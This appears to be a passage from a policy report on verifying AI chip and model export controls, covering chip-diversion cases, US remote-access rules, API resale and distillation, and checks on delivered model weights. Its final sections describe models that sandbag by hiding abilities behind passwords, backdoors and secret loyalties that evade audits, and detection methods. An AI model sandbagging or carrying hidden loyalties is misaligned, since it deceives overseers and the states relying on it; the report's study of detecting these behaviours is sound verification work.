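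Nvidia responded in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found nothing missing. In December it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but did not say how many chips the warehouses held. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had counted every one.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia gave US officials a count that was 50,000 too low for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. An inspector working from a list with that gap could find every chip on it while 50,000 others were missing. It is unclear whether Nvidia's audit used that count, or whether the two gaps of 50,000 concern the same chips.

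Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November, however, Megaspeed still received about $787 million worth of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at least 17,544 in all, according to trade records from Malaysia. Chris McGuire suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the chips may have come from Aivres, a major supplier to Megaspeed. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies could sell chips to Aivres without a license because US rules did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

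Megaspeed had looked unusual from the start. McGuire notes that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore entity acquired it. Three weeks before the acquisition, the United States had barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then became its main customer and reportedly lent it money. Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time, so there may have been no violation involving the 86,000 chips that Nvidia located.

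Grunewald relays a report by The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies. That is more chips than in all of Epoch AI's documented cases combined. The report, which cites two people who know the executive, is unproven, and it is unclear how far the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

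Huang admitted for the first time that smugglers were taking Nvidia chips to China when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia's immediate partners, including Megaspeed, were responsible. He said Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion.

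Under further questioning, Huang said that some boxes of chips were still waiting for installation, and that Nvidia's staff got the impression Megaspeed did not want them to look inside. When Nvidia's general counsel learned of this, he stopped shipments to the company, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Inspectors who cannot open every box can truthfully report that they found no diversion, but their report is weak evidence about the boxes they did not open. A person familiar with a call in about August 2026 told reporters that the general counsel had also blamed the break with Megaspeed on bad publicity around one of its executives.

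Nvidia was also a poor choice of inspector. It had supplied the company it was checking, and *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive among the subjects of the hearing. A sending state would want someone more independent to repeat the count, though neither fact shows that it was wrong.

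McGuire thinks Huang could not or would not answer the most important question, which was how many chips went to China or to Chinese shell companies. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so.

### Who is liable after a resale

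Those references to belief matter because a seller's liability under US law depends heavily on what it knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells their chips, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because a warning sign in a transaction, known as a red flag, obliges the seller to make inquiries, and the seller may not deliberately avoid information that would reveal a problem.

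Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law continues to apply to the goods. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case may require the Justice Department to obtain the suspect's extradition. Tracing chips through a foreign company's records is often impractical unless that company's government helps.

A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each seller has a legal reason to examine its own customer but much less reason to find out who buys from that customer. Sellers near the start of the chain can therefore be honestly unaware of a diversion at the end. By McGuire's account, Huang said at the hearing that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. In the Megaspeed case, the legal question may be whether the sudden change of ownership and the lack of money were red flags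 that Nvidia should have pursued.

### How many people BIS has for checks abroad

Government inspectors could ask the questions that sellers leave out, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few inspectors. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering every kind of controlled product, not just chips. BIS carried out 1,786 of these checks after shipment and only 54 before.

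Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. The head of BIS told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that he had 12 of these officers and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). With 12 officers, each would have averaged about 135 checks in the year, or more than one every two working days. A single office in Singapore covers Singapore, Malaysia and Australia, according to an undated BIS page, *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*.

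The number of officers abroad may since have grown. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* describes a budget request for fiscal year 2027 that would raise it from 25 to more than 65. The request would nearly double BIS's total budget, from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Congress would have to approve the money.

More officers would not be enough by themselves. In 2023 CNAS calculated that BIS would have to inspect only about 460 randomly chosen chips a year to be 90% confident, every six months, that smugglers had not taken 10,000 or more out of a million. That is roughly a quarter of the number of post-shipment checks BIS now makes on all goods. But BIS had no registry from which to choose chips at random, and it would need more inspections if replicas fooled some inspectors.

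### Small shipments

The buyers in both large cases placed orders worth billions of dollars. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smaller cases in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies that had received little vetting supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts.

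C4ADS also identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply a price of roughly $31,000 per chip. At that price, an average shipment would have held eight or nine chips, about as many as a typical AI server holds.

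The total is only about 0.5% of Company-1's purchases. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its method works best when smugglers describe their goods accurately, and would probably miss servers repacked in unmarked boxes.

### Which checks failed

In the Super Micro case, the servers apparently did reach Company-1, so a certificate confirming their arrival could have been accurate. The false documents concerned who would use the servers and where. Delivery records were a bigger problem in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia's figures for sales through partners were incomplete, so nobody could tell how many chips a later inspection should find.

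Later checks had weaknesses in both cases. Super Micro's auditors allegedly saw replicas, and Nvidia's staff met resistance over unopened boxes. Switching on a sample of machines would have exposed the replicas, and opening the boxes might have settled the doubts about Megaspeed. The government also inspected Company-1 about seven months after the alleged $510 million in shipments. Even a perfect inspection that December could only have confirmed the loss and prevented further sales.

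The first mistakes were in identifying the buyers, and they look the easiest to have avoided. Grunewald relays a report that a Bangkok firm, OBON, received the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, and points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller could have asked where the electricity would come from. A seller could also have asked how Megaspeed, with $5.7 million in cash, would pay for billions of dollars' worth of chips. If the answer was a loan from Alibaba, the seller would have had good reason to ask who the real customer was.

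Screening buyers can work. Within two weeks of the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors charged three other people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the three failed its checks and received no chips from it. But an order for a single server would not have raised the same questions about electricity or money, so better screening would probably work better against large schemes than against the small shipments C4ADS found.

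A buyer rejected by one company can try another, as Megaspeed's imports after Nvidia's ban suggest. Until November 2026, sellers could ship chips to Megaspeed without a license because it was formally a Singaporean company, so BIS had no application to review. A new rule requires licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so BIS can examine the buyer before any seller ships.

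## Access to computing power and models that the sending side keeps

The US rule of November 2026 that requires licenses for chip sales to Malaysia and its neighbors also covers a trade in which no chip has to cross a border. A company in China can use chips or an AI model without possessing them. It can rent chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet, or send questions to a model that runs on the developer's own machines.

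Verifying protection then means establishing who uses the access, how much they use and what they use it for, because there is no object to count or locate. Much of the evidence is in the provider's own records. The provider can cut off a customer within minutes, but it cannot take back what the customer has already made or learned.

| | Remote computing | API access |
|---|---|---|
| What the user controls | The programs that run on the rented chips | The questions sent to the model |
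| What the provider can record | Customer, number of chips, hours, network traffic | Customer, questions and answers |
| Main forms of misuse | Renting through a front company, training a forbidden model | Reselling accounts, training a rival model on the answers |
| What the provider cannot take back | A model trained on the chips | Answers it has already sent |

Remote computing often involves three countries. For example, an American company sells chips to a Malaysian operator, which rents their computing power to a firm in China. The United States is the sending state and Malaysia is the receiving state, so the Malaysian operator has to prove facts about its customers, even though it may have commercial reasons to avoid learning them.

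### Finding out who the customer is

A know-your-customer check is an inquiry into who a buyer or user is, who owns it and what it does. Banks make these checks when people open accounts. A data-center operator would ask for the customer's registration papers, trace its ownership to the ultimate parent company, check who pays the bills, and ask what the customer plans to run.

Tracing the owners is usually the hardest part. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of the firm that wants the chips. The Beijing company is entitled to only 36% of the firm's profits (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote everyone else at both levels. An operator that looked only for a majority share of the profits would miss it. Owners can also change after the firm passes the check, so the operator has to repeat it.

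When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its review of H200 chip sales to China in January, one of its conditions was know-your-customer checks on remote users. Without these checks, an approved Chinese buyer could rent computing time on the chips to a military laboratory.

### Auditing how much each customer gets

An operator can know its customers and still misreport how much computing it gives them. An audit of provisioned capacity compares records that should agree:

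1. The auditor establishes how many chips the data center has, using the location and inventory checks that apply to any exported chip.
2. The operator hands over the logs of its scheduling software, which assigns chips to customers and records the times.
3. The auditor compares the logs with invoices, bank payments and electricity use.
4. The auditor traces the largest customers to their owners, and asks any reseller among them for the same records about its own customers.

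Electricity meter readings are a useful check on the usage logs because the scheduling software does not produce them. An H100 uses up to 700 watts when busy and roughly a tenth of that when idle. If the logs show 1,000 chips as idle but a hidden customer is running them at full power, the data center will draw about 0.6 megawatts more than it would if the logs were accurate. The readings cannot identify the customer, but the discrepancy gives the auditor a reason to ask how the chips are being used.

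Resellers make the last step necessary. Suppose the agreement allows forbidden companies no more than 750 chips in total. The operator rents 500 chips to one forbidden company and declares the rental. It also rents 600 to a Singapore reseller, which passes 300 of them to another forbidden company. Forbidden companies now have 800 chips, but the operator's own logs record only 500 going to them.

A limit on large customers is easier to audit than a complete ban. In a data center with 4,000 chips, at most five customers can have more than 750 each, so the auditor can investigate all of them thoroughly. A determined buyer would evade the limit by setting up 20 front companies with 40 chips each. The auditor would then have to look for links between small accounts, such as a shared bank or programs that start and stop at the same time.

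The logs show how much computing a customer used but not what the customer computed. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that a provider can often distinguish training a model from running one without reading the customer's data, because the two use chips and network connections differently. This distinction would help enforce a ban on training large models, but it would not reveal whether a model was for drug discovery or for designing weapons.

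### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until late 2026, US export controls largely did not cover rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity over the internet, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was mapping Chinese companies' legal rentals of chips abroad, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew attention to these rentals.

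The new rule took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using data centers in third countries. It requires a license to ship or transfer a chip when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule does not treat renting out a chip as an export.

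The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out further duties:

- Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.
- If a data center starts serving such companies after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must obtain a license.
- A data center that already served them must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions.

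BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the trade. It lets BIS examine a customer in advance and perhaps attach conditions, such as regular audits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a holder must obtain a license for a change of use even if it took no part in the original sale. A company that buys second-hand chips in Thailand and rents them to a Chinese firm is therefore covered.

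The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. This gives a receiving state a reason to supervise its data centers, even though it has made no promises to the United States.

### How much computing the threshold allows

A data center needs a license for these customers only if it gives them more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16). The threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a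 TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them would reach the threshold.

The largest AI developers use far more chips than this. The first version of xAI's Colossus data center had 100,000 H100s in 2024, more than 130 times the threshold. But 758 chips can still train a useful model. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a model released in December 2024, gives a training total of 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same speed on such calculations but slower links between chips. A customer with 758 chips could supply that many hours in about five months (2,788,000 / 758 ≈ 3,678 hours).

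TPP also measures speed rather than the total amount of computing. Renting 8,000 H100s for one month provides about 5.8 million chip-hours and far exceeds the threshold, while renting 700 for a year provides 6.1 million and stays below it. The limit therefore delays patient customers more than it stops them. Delay has some value when better models appear every few months, and a low limit on speed makes it harder to serve a model to millions of users.

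### Ways around the rule

A customer could stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as one. A customer using 700 H100s in each of ten separate data centers would have 7,000 chips without reaching the threshold at any of them. Training one large model across the sites would be difficult without network links, and those links would cause BIS to count the sites together. But the customer could run a finished model for many users, or generate training data, without such links. A Verifier would therefore have to compare customer lists from different operators, which compete with each other and may not want to share them.

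The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But online retailers and social media companies are also among the large developers of language models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. An operator that relies on the exemption has to show what its customer's programs do, which is much harder than showing how many chips the customer has.

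Another gap is that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. The rule applies only when somebody exports or transfers a chip, and a chip that an American supplier delivers inside the United States has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS power over remote access itself.

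As in other export cases, liability depends on what a company knew, so what BIS accepts as a sufficient inquiry into a data center's customers will matter a great deal. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

The rule's early commercial effects seem large. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries the rule names, and that banks have paused related loans. Data-center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. If so, a rule about access may put many chips on the second-hand market, and the sending state would again have to worry about smuggling.

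### Reselling access to a model

A user of an API controls less than a customer who rents chips. The provider chooses the model, can refuse a question, and can record every exchange. But accounts are easy to pass on. A broker in a permitted country opens accounts, pays the normal price and forwards questions from customers whom the provider would reject. All the traffic then seems to the provider to come from the broker.

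Providers have responded by checking who owns a customer as well as where it is located. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not offer its models, such as China. This stops a Chinese company from getting access through its own Singapore subsidiary, but not through an unrelated broker who lies about who the customers are.

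The resale trade is large enough to have affected scientific research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer access to well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. In about 46% of identity tests on three of these services, the answers did not match the advertised model, so resellers can cheat buyers as well as the provider.

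In a deal between states, the receiving government might give accounts to hospitals, schools and companies. It could tie each account to a named organization and limit it to the number of questions that organization plausibly needs. If a clinic with 20 doctors sends questions all night in several languages, it has probably shared its password. Small-scale resale would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work, but it would do the sending state little harm.

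### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer writes many questions, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones, without ever seeing the stronger model's weights. In an early example from March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made a small model called Alpaca by training an open model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total.

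Researchers disagreed about how much ability distillation transfers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but gained little on tasks that those answers did not cover well. On this view, a rival needs a strong model of its own before distillation can help it much.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer give more reason for concern, because each answer can show a method as well as a result. In 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own R1 model. One of these smaller models solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47.0%. DeepSeek had full access to R1's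 reasoning. A rival using an API may not get that access, because several providers show users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to make this kind of training harder.

A developer that distills a model without permission has diverted its access to a forbidden use, even if it paid for every question. Distillation is less complete than theft of the weights, since the copier must supply its own model and chips and will usually end up with a weaker model. But closing the copier's account after it has the answers cannot undo the transfer.

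### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

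Other American developers made similar accusations that month. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 questions designed to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. That is reasonable evidence of who sent the questions, but showing how much the answers improved the Chinese models would require comparing versions trained with and without them.

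Limits on each account are not enough, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic had to find patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

A government partner could hide misuse even more easily. Suppose a receiving state's public services send 2 million questions a day, or 730 million a year. Someone who diverted 2.2% of that traffic could match the volume of all three campaigns combined. A cap on total use low enough to prevent this would also make the service useless for its intended purpose, so the provider has to look at what the questions are about.

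Automatic detection will also flag innocent users. Imagine that 1,000 of a provider's 1 million accounts are collecting answers for a rival. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 guilty accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be guilty. A provider can reasonably slow down flagged accounts or ask them for more information, but a sending state that cut off a partner's hospitals on this evidence would usually be wrong.

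A provider may also be able to detect distillation afterwards. It can watermark its model's answers with a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers do not notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on such text picks up traces of the pattern. If the suspect model's weights were public, the researchers could detect these traces with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A rival that expects the test could make detection harder by rewriting the answers before training on them and by keeping its weights private.

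### Whether the promised model is the one answering

The receiving state also has to check the provider, which could save money by running a smaller model than the one it promised, or a compressed version of that model. The receiving state sees only the text of the answers, and asking the model for its name proves nothing because the provider can control the reply.

Rented chips are easier to check than models. The customer can run its own programs on them, including the attestation and speed tests that a buyer would use at delivery. It can also run a demanding job on all the chips at once to make sure that the operator has not promised the same chips to somebody else.

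A customer can test a model by asking it questions with known answers. Suppose the promised model gets 80% right and a cheap substitute gets 70%. With 400 questions, random variation is about 2 percentage points either way, so the customer would almost certainly notice the difference. If the substitute is instead a compressed version of the promised model that gets 79%, the customer would need about 10,000 questions to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

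A more sensitive method compares the wording of answers, since models give varied answers to the same question and each has its own pattern of variation. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe a procedure for this:

1. The tester sends the same questions to the service several times and collects the answers.
2. It collects answers to the same questions from a trusted copy of the promised model.
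3. It calculates how different the two collections are.
4. It shuffles the answers between the collections many times, to see how large a difference would arise by chance.

With about ten answers per question and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. When the researchers tested commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of the 11 may have compressed the model or changed its settings rather than replaced it, and the test cannot distinguish these cases.

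Repeating the test catches more substitutions but also raises more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a state tests an honest provider every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The state would do better to treat a failed test as a reason to run a larger one than as proof of a breach.

The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which a customer can obtain for an open model but not for a secret one. For a secret model, the receiving state could collect answers when it first accepts the service and compare later answers with them. This would show whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the right model at the start. The contract would have to name a fixed version, because legitimate improvements also change the answers.

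A dishonest provider could also use the cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text-based tests become much weaker against this tactic and compressed models. A provider that recognized the test questions could also answer them with the real model. The receiving state should therefore draw its tests from ordinary work and send them from ordinary accounts. Confidential computing could offer stronger evidence if the hardware signed a statement of which model produced each answer.

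### Who else can read the data

A ministry that uses a foreign model may send it medical records or draft laws. The provider can promise not to keep or read them. Auditors can examine the provider's access rules and deletion logs, but they cannot rule out a hidden copy.

The provider's own government may also overrule the promise. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate committee that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent. A foreign government may therefore be able to obtain data from servers inside the receiving state if a company from its own country operates them.

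Courts can have the same effect. In May 2025, an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new conversations lasted until late September. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. A receiving state is therefore safer with a service that never records its questions than with one that promises to delete them.

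Keeping a customer's questions private makes it harder for the provider to detect distillation, which requires examining what customers ask. If a customer encrypts its questions or forbids any record of them, the provider loses most of the evidence. The two sides could let an automatic filter examine each question and keep only a count of suspicious ones. They could also have staff from both countries review the flagged questions together. Either arrangement gives the sending state less evidence than full records would, so it might offer this privacy only with models it considers less dangerous.

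### Whether access will last

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. A foreign customer could have followed every term of its contract and still lost access to them for 19 days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says that this and related measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

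Nineteen days is a long interruption for a public service. A contract for online computing might promise that the service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure a month. But such contracts usually excuse the provider when a government order stops it from providing the service, so a customer that checked only the provider's technical reliability would have missed the risk of such an order.

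The risk of losing access can also come from decisions made outside Washington. In July 2025, the American company Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

No test can verify that access will continue, because that depends on what the sending government decides later. The receiving state can, however, test how well it would cope with losing access by switching an important service to a backup for a day and measuring what stops working. It can also check that its data and software are in a form that another provider could use.

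A second supplier helps only if the same event is unlikely to stop both. If two suppliers each have an independent 5% chance of a long interruption in a given year, the chance that both have one that year is 0.25%. If both operate under the same government, a single order could stop them together, and the chance of losing both could be close to 5%. Two American suppliers might not have been enough in the summer of 2026, since OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

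The sending state could reduce the risk by promising in the agreement to interrupt access only for listed reasons and to give notice first. The receiving state would learn whether the sending state would keep this promise only when the sending state had a reason to break it. The sending state may also resist long notice periods, because it gave access rather than possession partly so it could stop a dangerous use quickly. The two states might agree on immediate suspension for a single user caught in a violation, and on several months' notice before an interruption that affects the whole country.

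## Copies of trained models handed to the receiving state

A receiving state that holds its own copy of a model's weights does not have to worry about the provider cutting off access. For the same reason, the sending state gives up nearly all its control. It can notice a missing chip more easily than a copied file, because copying leaves the original in place.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. The copy would work as well as the original and cost almost nothing to make.

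The need for chips to run a stolen model offers only limited protection. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold this model. A thief could therefore run it on two ordinary AI servers, although serving millions of users would take many more.

Model weights can't be lent the way chips can. When a chip lease ends, the owner can count the returned chips. A state that promises to delete a model can show an empty drive, but it can't prove that it kept no other copy.

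### Checking that the file is the right one

Delivery of a file is easier to check than delivery of a chip. The receiving state can use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula calculates from the entire file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code under a modern formula such as SHA-256.

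The two states first agree on a particular copy, perhaps after testing it together, and each records the copy's hash. When the file arrives, the receiving state calculates the file's hash. If the hashes match, it has the agreed file, whatever route the file took.

Harack and colleagues describe a public model registry that lists each model's identifying code, its creator, its test results and the computing used to train it. A receiving state could check its file's code against the registry to confirm that the file is the one outside experts examined.

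The hash doesn't show what the file does, so the codes will still match if the developer planted something harmful before recording the hash. This could be ordinary malicious software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can hide malware in model files so that merely loading the model runs it. Conventional security scanners can look for this kind of tampering, but not for behavior the model learned in training.

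### Testing what the model can do

The receiving state can test its copy on its own machines, using questions the sender never sees. After that, the sender cannot quietly swap in a cheaper model, as an API provider could.

Harack and colleagues point out that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users often discover new ones months after release. Tests can therefore confirm that the model can translate medical records as promised, but not that it is unable to do something else.

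A sender could also deliver a model with its best abilities hidden, because developers can train a model to perform badly unless the question contains a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the other team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the concealing models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

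Restoring the hidden abilities was much easier than detecting that they were hidden. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought both concealing models back to full performance. Some models that had no hidden abilities also improved, so an improvement did not prove that abilities had been hidden. A buyer that only wants the ability does not need to know whether it was hidden.

This remedy worked only when the training example came from the same kind of task, so the buyer must know which abilities to look for. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

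### Checking how the developer made it

Training records provide evidence that testing the model cannot. A developer can save the model at regular intervals during training, together with the data and settings used in each interval. The receiving state then picks some intervals at random, reruns them, and checks that it gets nearly the same weights. Researchers call this proof-of-learning.

If there are 1,000 stages of equal length, rerunning 20 takes about 2% of the original training compute. If the developer lied about 50 stages, the chance of catching at least one lie is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it lied about only five, the chance falls to about 10%, and planting a hidden behavior may take very little training.

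The developer may not need to lie, because it could put the harmful examples in the declared training data. A rerun would then reproduce the harmful model exactly, and nobody can read trillions of words closely enough to find a few poisoned passages. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to test for data and code designed to fool this kind of check.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain training methods, a developer can plant a backdoor even while using exactly the data and method it was told to use, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. The two states could counter this technique by choosing those numbers together, but they would have to do so before training began, which doesn't help a state that wants a model that has already been trained.

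Full records would also show the receiving state how to build a similar model. A sender that wants to share one model but not its methods will probably refuse to hand over the records.

### Why a hidden behavior can survive these checks

A backdoor in a trained model is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a phrase, a topic or a kind of user. Between states, the most worrying example is a secret loyalty, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines as a measurable rise, when the trigger is present, in the probability of answers that favor a specific actor. A model might give sound advice on trade policy to everyone except the officials of one ministry. As the paper's title states, such narrow loyalties can escape auditors who only question the model.

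An auditor who has a model's weights may still be unable to find a backdoor in it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that for a large class of networks, a developer can produce backdoored models that are statistically almost identical to honestly trained ones. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which limits how well any test can tell the two groups apart, however much computing power it uses. If the distance is 0.01, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honestly trained models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones.

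The proof rules out a general method that could certify any network as clean, but it does not show that every secret loyalty is undetectable. It does not cover every kind of AI model, and the backdoor it constructs only lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

### What current detectors find

Practical backdoors are often cruder than the theoretical ones. Microsoft found that backdoored language models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor and can leak them when given the right prompt. Parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole, which makes triggers easier to find. Microsoft's scanner uses these weaknesses to reconstruct likely triggers. Microsoft reports that the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and raised few false alarms.

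The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a subtle bias in policy advice would be harder to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak signs of memorized examples.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean:

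1. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. They give both models a wider range of prompts.
3. They measure how much the internal activity of the two models differs on each prompt.
4. They read the prompts with the largest differences for clues to the trigger.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns everything except the hidden behavior. One suspect model favored redistributing wealth only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On this model, the method scored about 0.63 for ranking relevant prompts near the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scored 0.31. It did much better on some cruder backdoors, scoring 0.91 on one that disabled a model's safeguards.

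These results are encouraging, but a real auditor would have a harder job. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasonably assuming that any large collection would contain some. The method also needs a clean model similar enough to imitate the suspect model, which may not exist for a secret model far more advanced than its rivals.

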